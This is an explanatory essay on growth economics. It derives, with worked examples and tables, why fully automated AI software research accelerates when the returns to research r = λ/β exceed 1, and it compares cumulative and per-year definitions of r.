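# Deriving the threshold for self-accelerating AI software research from idea production functions

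## What question does the threshold answer, and what goes into it?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI progress keeps speeding up through better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Software here means everything except the chips: training methods, model designs, data, and the code that runs the models. AI systems already do some of the research that improves this software. At the AI company Anthropic, they wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If AI systems did all the research on AI software, every improvement would also improve the workforce that looks for the next one. Would the next improvement then take less time to find than the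 last one did, or more?

It could go either way, because two forces work against each other. One is the growth of the research workforce. If a company learns to run its AI researchers on half the computation, it can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match human experts at running costs like today's, one leading developer's present hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.

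The other force is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover an idea only once, and they tend to discover the easy ones first, so later researchers have to work harder for an improvement of the same size. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI that were among the easiest gains available: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

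*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, takes its names for the two outcomes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The outcome is "foom" if a given proportional improvement in software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research that follows, and "fizzle" if it leads to a less than proportional one. Which one occurs depends on whether the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, so evidence of only one of these trends can't settle the question. Most of the literature measures both on a common scale with one equation from the economics of growth.

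### Levels, growth rates and elasticities

The equation links the software level, A, to research effort, E. The software level is how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing hardware yields. It has no natural unit, so we can set it to 1 today; when A reaches 2, the same data centre does twice the work it does today. Research effort is research input per unit of time, such as the number of researchers at work this year or the number of AI systems doing equivalent work.

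A growth rate is a proportional change per unit of time. If A rises from 100 to 110 in a year, its growth rate is 10%. If it later rises from 200 to 210 in a year, the gain is the same, but the growth rate is only 5%. A quantity with a constant growth rate grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals (about every seven years at 10% a year). "Acceleration" in this debate means the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Equal absolute gains each year therefore count as a slowdown, because the growth rate falls.

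An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. If 1% more researchers make progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. A constant elasticity appears in a formula as an exponent, so with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

### The idea production function

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies. Applied to AI software it reads:

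dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

On the left, dA/dt is the rate at which the software level rises over time. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale and depends on the units for A and E. It affects how fast A changes, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not change the kind of path A follows, which is determined by the exponents.

λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually one expects less, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's work, and some research is hard to divide up at all. Take λ = 0.5 and a laboratory with 100 researchers. Hiring another 100 raises the pace by 41%. To double the pace, the laboratory needs 400.

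β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the pace of progress into the growth rate of the software level, g_A:

g_A = θ·E^λ·A^(−β)

This is the same equation in another form. Each 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate that a given research effort produces by β%. Suppose β = 0.5 and 100 researchers raise A by 10% a year when A is 1. When A reaches 4, the same 100 people raise it by only 5% a year, since 4^(−0.5) is one half. Getting back to 10% would take 200 researchers if λ = 1, but 400 if λ = 0.5, because the extra people get in each other's way. The number of researchers needed to keep growth steady therefore depends on both β and λ.

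In many of his papers Jones writes the exponent on A as φ (phi), where φ = 1 − β. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a survey of the field, Jones (2021) says he switches between the two notations. When φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers add more units of A per year than their predecessors did, and when φ is negative, past discoveries cause them to add fewer. In the example with β = 0.5, φ is also 0.5, and the 100 researchers at A = 4 add twice as many units per year as they did at A = 1. Yet A's growth rate has halved, because A has quadrupled. "Ideas get harder to find" therefore refers to proportional improvements, and it can be true while each researcher's absolute output is rising.

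Authors use different symbols, and one difference can mislead readers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use φ for the quantity that Jones and most of the AI literature call β. A φ of 0.5 happens to mean the same thing under both conventions, but a φ of 2 means that ideas get harder to find quite fast in Erdil and Besiroglu's notation and easier to find in Jones's.

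Using the equation also requires choosing how to measure A. A chess program's progress, for instance, could be measured in rating points or in the computing time it saves, which grow differently. According to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) in *Estimating Idea Production*, the equation suits a measure of A if exponentially growing research input should eventually produce exponential growth in that measure. For the feedback question, a further reason to measure A as work done per unit of hardware is that this work goes back into research.

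Effort is the more problematic of the two. Because the equation treats effort, E, as a single number, it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI system would be as good as a better system. This matters less if the AI systems can already do every research task, because extra copies then add more of the same kind of labour.

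### Where the equation came from

Jones was correcting the model in *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), which made the output of new designs proportional both to the skilled labour in research and to the existing stock of designs. In the notation above, that means λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate is g_A = θ·E. Each researcher adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, 2,000 produce 4% a year indefinitely.

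To justify letting knowledge help research, Romer compared two engineers with the same years of education, one working today and the other a century earlier. Today's engineer gets more done by drawing on a hundred more years of solutions to design problems. This supports some positive effect of A on research, but it does not show that the effect is exactly proportional, as β = 0 requires. Romer acknowledged that unlimited growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model", because it depends on proportionality. He assumed proportionality partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He added that whether they were diminishing was an empirical question that theory could not resolve.

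Jones took up the empirical question in two 1995 papers, "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth" and "Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models". *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises the test in the second paper. US growth rates show no large, lasting changes, so whatever determines growth must show none either, unless several changes cancel out. The number of researchers fails this test badly, because it had multiplied. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that Romer's version predicts an exponentially rising growth rate if population grows exponentially and a constant share of people work in research. US income per person has instead grown at a fairly stable 2% or so a year for 150 years. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, raises the same problem for research's share of the workforce and time spent acquiring skills, which both rose without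 a corresponding rise in growth.

His remedy was to let φ fall below 1, or equivalently to let β rise above 0. With any β above 0, lasting exponential growth needs research effort that keeps growing. Suppose instead that effort is constant, λ and β both equal 1, and A starts at 1 and grows by 10% in the first year. The pace dA/dt is then constant, so A gains 0.1 every year. The first doubling takes 10 years, the second takes 20 and the third takes 40. A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

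Economists call models of this kind "semi-endogenous". Growth is endogenous because it comes from research inside the economy. It is only partly endogenous because the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, which ultimately depends on population growth, and the model takes population growth as given.

The long-run rate follows from the growth-rate form in one step. On a balanced growth path, research effort and the software level both grow at constant exponential rates. For g_A to stay constant, the boost from rising E must exactly offset the drag from rising A. Effort growing at rate g_E contributes λ·g_E, and the drag is β·g_A. Setting the two equal gives

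g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

With λ = 1 and β = 2, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains growth of 2% a year in A. Doubling the number of researchers once and leaving it there makes A grow faster at first, but its growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level. A still ends up permanently higher than it would have been.

The drift can be very slow. Jones calculates how long an economy growing at 2% a year takes to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%. It takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. A small positive β can therefore look much like the β of zero in Romer's model over a few decades.

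Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others defended β = 0 by proposing that a larger population creates more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each kind stays the same. Romer's equation could then hold for every product line without growth exploding. Jones points out that this works only if the number of product lines rises exactly in proportion to population. Growth still explodes if the number rises more slowly, and long-run growth again depends on population growth if it rises faster. Later studies of individual technologies, where researchers do not spread out in this way, also favour a β above 0. Writers on AI have mostly sided with Jones, and Tadepalli describes Jones's equation as the benchmark model of idea production.

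### The ratio of λ to β

The factor λ/β in the balanced growth formula has a name, the returns to research effort, and a symbol:

r = λ/β

On a balanced growth path, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. Quite different fields can have the same r. For example, r is 1 both in a field where researchers rarely duplicate work but ideas quickly get harder to find (λ = 1, β = 1) and in a field where they duplicate a lot of work but ideas get harder to find slowly (λ = 0.3, β = 0.3).

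In Jones's economy, r converts the growth rate of research effort into the growth rate of A, and research effort grows with population regardless of A. When AI research is fully automated, research effort depends on A. Epoch AI sets it equal to c·A, where c is the fixed stock of computing hardware, so doubling the software level A also doubles the research workforce. A then enters the growth-rate equation twice, raising growth through λ and lowering it through β. According to Chan and colleagues, progress fades if r is below 1, holds steady if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Substituting c·A for E and comparing the two exponents shows why the threshold is exactly 1.

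## Why does software progress start to accelerate at r = 1?

Under full automation, research effort E equals c·A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = θ·(c·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = θ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

The software level A now appears only once on the right, with the exponent λ − β. The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls with A if λ is smaller. If they are equal, A drops out (any positive number to the power 0 is 1) and the growth rate stays at θ·c^λ, which is ordinary exponential growth. Dividing both sides of λ > β by β, which is positive whenever ideas get harder to find, gives λ/β > 1, which is the condition r > 1.

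Suppose λ is 1 and software grows by 10% a year when A is 1. When A reaches 4, the AI workforce is four times as large. If β is 0.5 (r = 2), a given workforce produces half as much growth as before, so growth doubles to 20% a year. If β is 1 (r = 1), a given workforce produces a quarter as much growth, which exactly offsets the larger workforce and leaves growth at 10%. If β is 2 (r = 0.5), a given workforce produces a sixteenth as much growth, so growth falls to 2.5%.

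We can also get this result by asking how much research effort steady growth requires. Each time the software level A doubles, effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r), to offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas. Under full automation, doubling A also doubles the AI workforce. That is more than enough when r = 2, since steady growth then requires only about 1.41 times the effort, but too little when r = 0.5, since it then requires four times the effort.

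Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and just over 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

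Without the feedback loop, a constant human workforce produces a growth rate proportional to A^(−β), which rises with A only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms don't meet this condition. Whitfill and Wu (2025) call it "fairly implausible" in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When AI effort rises with A, progress can accelerate even if β is positive, as long as β is below λ.

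Whitfill and Wu write the condition for this loop as φ + λ > 1, which is the same as λ > β because φ = 1 − β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same substitution but uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the returns to research both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5, while the returns to research are 2.

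### Why more hardware changes only the pace

Whether progress accelerates depends on how λ compares with β, and not on θ or c, which each multiply the growth rate by a factor that is the same at every software level. A developer with twice the hardware goes through the same sequence of software levels 2^λ times as fast. If progress would slow down with the original hardware, it also slows down with twice as much, but from a higher starting speed.

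Full automation would bring a one-off jump in research effort, because AI researchers would greatly outnumber the human ones. Forethought guesses that this jump might cut the time software takes to double from about six months to a month or two. The jump would happen whether r is 0.5 or 3, but r determines whether the pace then rises or falls from its new level.

### How much longer or shorter each doubling takes

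The growth-rate equation also gives the length of each doubling relative to the last. At every point on the way from A = 2 to A = 4, the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times what it was at the corresponding point on the way from 1 to 2. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the first, and the same factor applies to every later doubling. Since β = λ/r, we can also write it as

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r−1))

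Forethought's examples agree with this formula. They leave out duplication between researchers, so λ is 1. Forethought defines r by cumulative research, but this gives the same factor when λ is 1. With r = 0.7, the factor is 2^0.43, or 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With r = 3, the factor is 2^(−0.67), or 0.63, so each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before.

If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give a roughly 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. By Forethought's very rough comparison, the best AI systems currently improve by a similar amount each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. So a "fizzle" can still mean a year of fast progress. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

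These figures change if AI researchers duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ. If r stays at 3 but λ falls to 0.5, the factor becomes 2^(−0.33), or 0.79. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%. The table gives the factor for a few combinations of r and λ.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
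| λ = 0.5 | 1.16 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Whether the factor is above or below 1 depends only on r, but how far it is from 1 also depends on λ. Software with r = 3 and a lot of duplication accelerates no faster than software with r = 1.5 and none. λ also limits the acceleration. Even if ideas didn't get harder to find, the factor would be 2^(−λ), so with λ = 1 each doubling would take half as long as the last.

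A forecaster who knows r precisely could still be wrong about the timing of acceleration by a factor of two or more, because the timing also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. At these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They calculate that, from an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the growth rate would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, when it should be less than twice as fast because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

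When the factor is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings by a definite date (82 days after the start if r = 3, λ = 1 and the first doubling takes one month). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and the usual reading is that the model stops describing reality before that date.

### What the derivation assumes

Most of the assumptions serve to set η (eta), Tadepalli's symbol for the percentage by which research effort rises when the software level rises by 1%. If effort rises in proportion to A^η, the same substitution gives an exponent of λη − β, and progress accelerates when r·η exceeds 1. In the basic derivation η is 1, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1.

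The value η = 1 depends partly on full automation. Suppose humans and AI systems each supply half of the research effort, and each can replace the other. A 1% rise in A then raises total effort by only 0.5%, and progress at that moment speeds up only if r is above 2. Humans still do a large part of the work. At Anthropic, AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. An r above 1 today therefore wouldn't mean that AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration.

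AI labour also has to rise in proportion to A. This is true by definition if A is the amount of useful work that the hardware yields, but it may not be true of the improvements that people measure. Chan and colleagues consider two kinds of improvement. If better software lets AI researchers run on less compute, the same chips can run proportionally more of them. If it lets developers train models with less compute, they get more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". The result can be sensitive to it. For example, if η is 0.8 and r is 1.2, ηr is 0.96 and progress slows down.

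A developer could also lower η on purpose by moving a growing share of its AI workforce from improving capabilities to safety research as A rises. Effort on capabilities would then rise less than in proportion to A. Moving a constant share would instead work like a smaller c, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate if r is above 1. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β to calculate the share needed to hold progress to a constant exponential rate. It would have to reach 47% by the time A is ten times its present level, and 85% by the time A is a thousand times its present level.

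The hardware assumption works in the other direction. If c grows too, research effort grows faster than A does, which is why Epoch AI calls the fixed-compute case conservative. Suppose r is below 1 and hardware grows at a steady rate g_c. Effort then grows at g_A + g_c, and the balanced growth formula gives g_A = r·(g_A + g_c), or

g_A = g_c·r/(1−r)

With r = 0.8, software keeps improving at four times the growth rate of hardware. If the stock of chips were fixed, software progress would gradually slow. But developers keep buying chips, so an r below 1 would not by itself imply a slowdown.

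In the model, λ and β are constant, so comparing them once determines the whole path. In reality they will change. Software on fixed hardware must have some physical limit, and Forethought notes that r would be 0 there, since no amount of research could improve the software. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. λ might change much sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are. If λ falls as the workforce grows into the millions and β stays the same, r falls as well. So the condition is best read as applying at a given moment.

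The derivation also treats AI labour as the only input. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for acceleration if progress depends on experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need. Whitfill and Wu derive a stricter condition for research in which labour is a poor substitute for computing power.

Another assumption, which no symbol represents, is that an improvement enlarges the workforce the moment researchers find it. In practice a developer first has to train, test and deploy a new system, which can take months. Ord shows that a model with such delays can't reach infinity in finite time unless the delays themselves shrink towards zero, but growth can still accelerate. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, so that effort depends on the software level some months ago while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the level today, and prove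 that growth still becomes faster than exponential when r is above 1. With a three-month delay and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, if A has risen from its starting value of 1 to 100, it reaches 10,000 in the next 6.4 months and 100 million in the 6.4 months after that.

### A different loop has a different threshold

In the economy that Jones described, research effort grows with population, and long-run growth in A is steady whether r is below or above 1. If effort grows by 4% a year, the balanced growth formula gives long-run growth in A of 3.6% when r is 0.9 and 4.4% when r is 1.1. The idea production function alone therefore has no threshold at 1. A threshold appears only when A feeds back into research effort, and its value depends on how strong that feedback is.

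Erdil and colleagues give an example in which the threshold is lower. They use the same idea production function, but capital takes the place of research effort, and output can buy more capital. One can think of an economy that spends part of its income on computers, which then run AI researchers. The model has three equations, where Y is output, K is capital and ∝ means "is proportional to":

Y = A·K^α

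dK/dt ∝ Y

g_A ∝ A^(−β)·K^λ

The exponent α (alpha) is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. To find the threshold, look for the case in which everything grows at a constant exponential rate. The first equation then gives g_Y = g_A + α·g_K. The second requires capital and output to grow at the same rate, since otherwise the ratio of new capital to existing capital would keep changing. Replacing g_Y with g_K in the first equation gives

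g_A = (1−α)·g_K

The third equation gives the usual balanced growth formula, with capital as the research input:

g_A = r·g_K

Both can hold with positive growth only if r + α = 1. When r + α is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. When it is below 1, the economy keeps growing, but more slowly than any exponential.

The threshold is lower than in the software loop because an improvement in A has a larger effect on research. The improvement raises output, the extra output pays for more capital, and that capital produces more output to invest. On the balanced path, capital grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A, so η is 1/(1−α) instead of 1. With α = 0.6, for example, η is 2.5, and r must exceed only 0.4. If α is 0, extra capital produces no extra output, and the threshold returns to 1.

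Erdil and Besiroglu apply this condition to the whole US economy, for which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors estimated an r of about 0.32. Growth then accelerates if α is above 0.68. Economists often argue that α would be 1 if machines could do all the work, because doubling the number of machines would double output. Any positive r would then be enough. So with an r of 0.32, progress would fade in a loop that runs through software alone, but growth could still accelerate in an economy that can keep building more machines to do its research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with feedback between different fields of research.

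## Does r count cumulative research or research per year?

The condition r > 1 came from an equation that uses research effort per unit of time. But Eth and Davidson's Forethought report defines r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is the total effort so far. A laboratory that doubles its staff overnight doubles its research per year, but by the next morning it has added almost nothing to its cumulative research.

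Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count research input cumulatively because the level of a technology reflects all the work that has gone into it. Doubling the workforce overnight therefore doesn't immediately double the level of technology. By their definition, 200 people supply twice as much cumulative input in a year as 100 people do.

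The two definitions often appear side by side. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues also define r by growth rates, so that if inputs grow exponentially at g%, outputs grow at g·r%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from a production function with effort per unit of time, but then describes r in terms of cumulative research. As evidence, it uses the number of times software has doubled each time the number of human researchers has doubled. These definitions agree if research effort has grown exponentially for long enough. Otherwise, r for the same field can be above 1 under one definition and below 1 under another.

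### Adding up research over time

To compare the definitions, we need a version of the idea production function that contains research added up over time. Start from

dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

and multiply both sides by β·A^(β−1):

β·A^(β−1)·dA/dt = βθ·E^λ

By the chain rule, the left side is the rate at which A^β rises. The right side no longer contains A, so a given research effort adds the same amount to A^β per year however advanced the software is. With β = 0.5 and constant effort, for example, A^β might go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 at equal intervals, while A goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16.

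Adding up these amounts from a starting date, when the software level is A0, gives

A^β = A0^β + βθ·∫E^λ dt

Here ∫E^λ dt is the running total of E^λ since the starting date. Erdil and colleagues base their methods for estimating λ and β on this solution.

The running total adds up E^λ, while cumulative research adds up E. Tadepalli describes the running total as cumulative research "net of duplication". Suppose λ is 0.5. A hundred people working for one year add 10 to the total, since the square root of 100 is 10. Two hundred people working for one year add 14.1, while a hundred people working for two years add 20. Both of these larger projects use 200 person-years, but the longer one adds 41% more because fewer people are duplicating each other's work at any one time.

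If λ is 1, the running total is the research done since the starting date. Once this total is much larger than the starting term, doubling cumulative research doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times. This equals λ/β because λ is 1, so the two definitions of r agree whether effort rose, fell or stayed constant.

If λ is below 1, the definitions still agree on a balanced growth path. There, the balanced growth formula can be rearranged to give

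r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

When effort grows at a constant rate g_E, cumulative research eventually grows at g_E too. Each time effort doubles, cumulative research then also doubles, and A doubles r times. Tadepalli includes this condition in the definition of r, which is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research "along a balanced path".

### How the path of research effort changes the answer

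In a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, r is 0.8. The table shows what a doubling of research does in this field, depending on what doubles and how effort changes over time.

| What doubles | What happens | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, today | The pace of progress doubles 0.5 times (a factor of 1.41) | λ |
| Effort, permanently | A ends up 0.8 doublings higher (a factor of 1.74) | λ/β |
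| Cumulative research, with effort growing exponentially | A doubles 0.8 times (a factor of 1.74) | λ/β |
| Cumulative research, with effort constant | A doubles 1.6 times (a factor of 3.03) | 1/β |

The parameter r can't measure the immediate effect of research effort on the pace of progress. Epoch AI describes r > 1 as a proportional increase in AI research leading to a more-than-proportional increase in research output. If "output" meant the pace of progress at that moment, this could never happen with λ below 1, because doubling the effort would always less than double the pace. Davidson and Houlden use a separate parameter, p, for the immediate effect, which equals λ if labour is the only research input.

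Doubling effort permanently does eventually give r, but it can take a very long time. Suppose two laboratories have software that starts out improving by 10% a year. One doubles its staff, and both then keep their staff constant. After 10 years, the larger laboratory's software is 27% better than the other's. After 100 years it is 63% better, and the lead approaches 74%, which is the factor of 1.74 in the table.

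The figure of 1.6 for constant effort is the misleading one. Because β is larger than λ, each doubling of software under full automation would take 9% longer than the one before. But someone who studied a laboratory with a constant staff would find that software more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles, and might wrongly conclude that automated research in the field would accelerate.

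The laboratory did well because it doubled its cumulative research by working for longer, and so avoided the extra duplication that comes with a larger staff. In the automated loop, the additional research comes from a growing number of AI systems working at the same time. The same problem arises in a milder form when effort grows slowly. If the laboratory adds the same number of people every year, A eventually doubles 1.2 times per doubling of cumulative research. For that figure to fall to 1, the staff would have to grow with the cube of time.

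The constant-effort figure gives the wrong answer whenever β is between λ and 1, because 1/β is then above 1 while λ/β is below 1.

However, AI systems can also supply more research by thinking faster, which works more like having extra time. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In one of their calculations, only the extra copies suffer from duplication. The copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, even though each is a thirtyfold increase in labour. (Both factors are well below 30 partly because the calculation also allows for limited computing power for experiments.)

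If every software improvement went into speed, with the number of AI researchers constant, the figure of 1.6 would be correct, because the same researchers would fit more working time into each calendar year. If a share x of each proportional improvement goes into speed and the rest into copies, research responds to A with an elasticity of x + λ(1−x), which replaces λ in the comparison with β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, progress accelerates if x is more than a quarter. So λ should describe the kind of labour that better software would add, which may differ from the extra human researchers in historical data.

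### Research done before the count begins

Even when λ is 1, the starting term A0^β in the integrated equation complicates defining r by cumulative research. The effect appears in Eth and Davidson's toy model, where successive doublings of software take 2, 6 and 18 papers in the slowing version and 2, 3 and 4.5 in the accelerating one.

If r is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative papers, it should be the same at every stage, but it varies if the count of papers starts at zero. In the slowing version, software has doubled once after 2 papers and twice after 8. The second doubling took two doublings of papers, so r appears to be 0.5. Over the next doubling of software, papers go from 8 to 26, and r appears to be 0.59. In the accelerating version, the same calculation first gives 0.76, which is below 1 even though progress accelerates from the beginning, and then 1.08.

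The rule works exactly if we include a starting stock of papers, as the next table shows.

| Software level | Slowing: new papers | Slowing: with a stock of 1 | Accelerating: new papers | Accelerating: with a stock of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 26 | 27 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

In the slowing version, the stock of papers starts at 1 and triples each time software doubles, so r = log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. In the accelerating version, the stock starts at 4 and grows by half with each doubling, so r = log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.71.

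In the integrated equation, this starting stock is A0^β/(βθ), the amount of research that would have raised the software level from zero to A0 if the equation had always held. One can't find it by counting old papers. The two versions of the toy model start from the same software level and need the same 2 papers for the first doubling, but their starting stocks are 1 and 4, only because ideas get harder to find at different rates.

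Erdil and colleagues point out that the starting term would vanish if A had begun at zero and the equation had held ever since, but they think few fields meet both conditions. They suggest instead beginning the data early enough that A^β has since grown many times over, which makes the starting term too small to matter. But how early the data must begin depends on β, which is one of the things they want to estimate.

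Rearranging the growth-rate equation gives the size of the starting stock as 1/(β·g_A), measured in years of research at the present pace. If β is 0.625 and software grows by 32% a year, the stock is five years of research. If software grows by 64% a year, it is two and a half. A small stock grows quickly as new research is added, so fast progress can be a sign that a field is young.

This can distort the ratio of growth rates, too. Suppose again that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.625, and that research effort grows by 40% a year. On a balanced growth path, software would grow by 32% a year, and dividing 32 by 40 gives the correct r of 0.8. But if software currently grows by 64% a year, the division gives 1.6. As the stock builds up, software growth falls back towards 32%. The ratio is 0.98 after five years and 0.86 after ten. In a field that started with an unusually large stock, the ratio would instead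 begin below 0.8 and rise. (All these growth rates are continuously compounded.)

Erdil and colleagues call dividing the growth rates the "naive method" and recommend it only for rough estimates. They prove that it also works away from balanced growth if effort keeps rising and λ is large enough, because the most recent and largest effort then dominates the running total. With a small λ, it can be very inaccurate. For the chess program Stockfish, it gives an r about three times as high as their more careful method does.

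### The case for the cumulative definition

Cumulative research gives a simple way to see why the threshold is 1. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, 200 units of cumulative input have produced 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as new input, raising the total by 1%. When the total reaches 400 units, raising it by 1% takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40. Progress accelerates if output has more than doubled by then, because the total grows by more than 1%, and slows down if output has less than doubled.

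In software, the input is research and the output is A, which determines how much research the AI systems do next. If A is proportional to cumulative research to the power r, the growth rate of cumulative research is proportional to cumulative research to the power r − 1. Growth therefore accelerates when r is above 1, which is the same threshold as before. This derivation doesn't use λ or β explicitly, but it assumes that each unit of research adds the same amount however many researchers are working at once, which is the case λ = 1.

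Eth and Davidson also support the definition with experience curves, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. The rule that software doubles r times per doubling of cumulative research has the same mathematical form. It is reassuring that such a simple rule describes real technologies, and the rule also fits the idea that progress builds on past work.

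However, experience curves are weak evidence that cumulative research is what matters in an automated loop. They usually count units produced, not research. When production grows exponentially, annual and cumulative production also double in the same time, so plotting costs against annual production would give an equally good curve. Similarly, on a balanced growth path, we can't tell from the data whether progress depends on cumulative research or on research net of duplication. These two possibilities would imply different rates of progress if research effort suddenly jumped or stopped growing.

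Davidson and colleagues assume a power law between inputs and outputs, meaning that each doubling of input multiplies output by the same factor. They don't expect this to hold near a technology's physical limits, and they describe the whole piece as a rough research note.

Working with r directly is also more practical because the data needed to estimate it are easier to find. The production function has three unknown constants (θ, λ and β), and Erdil and colleagues show that identifying them takes at least four observations of A, along with the history of research effort between those observations. On a balanced growth path, the average growth rates of software and research effort are enough to calculate r, though not λ and β separately. Davidson and Houlden therefore use the evidence to estimate r. If it suggests an r of 2 and they then assume a higher λ, they also raise β to keep r at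 2.

### Cumulative research inside the automated loop

Under full automation, research effort doesn't stay constant, and it grows exponentially only if r is exactly 1. So neither of the table's figures for cumulative research applies in general. We can derive the correct figure from the equations already given. Let R stand for cumulative research, counted without any correction for duplication. AI systems add to it at the rate

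dR/dt = c·A

while the software level rises at the rate

dA/dt = θ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing the first equation by the second shows how much research each further unit of A takes:

dR/dA = (c^(1−λ)/θ)·A^(β−λ)

Adding this up over all the increases in A gives a total that eventually grows in proportion to A^(1+β−λ). (The exponent is positive, because λ is at most 1 and β is above 0.) For each doubling of cumulative research, A therefore eventually doubles

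1/(1+β−λ)

times. If λ is 1, this equals 1/β, which is r. If λ is below 1, it usually differs from r. In the field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, it is 0.89, compared with an r of 0.8. If β is instead 0.25, it is 1.33, compared with an r of 2.

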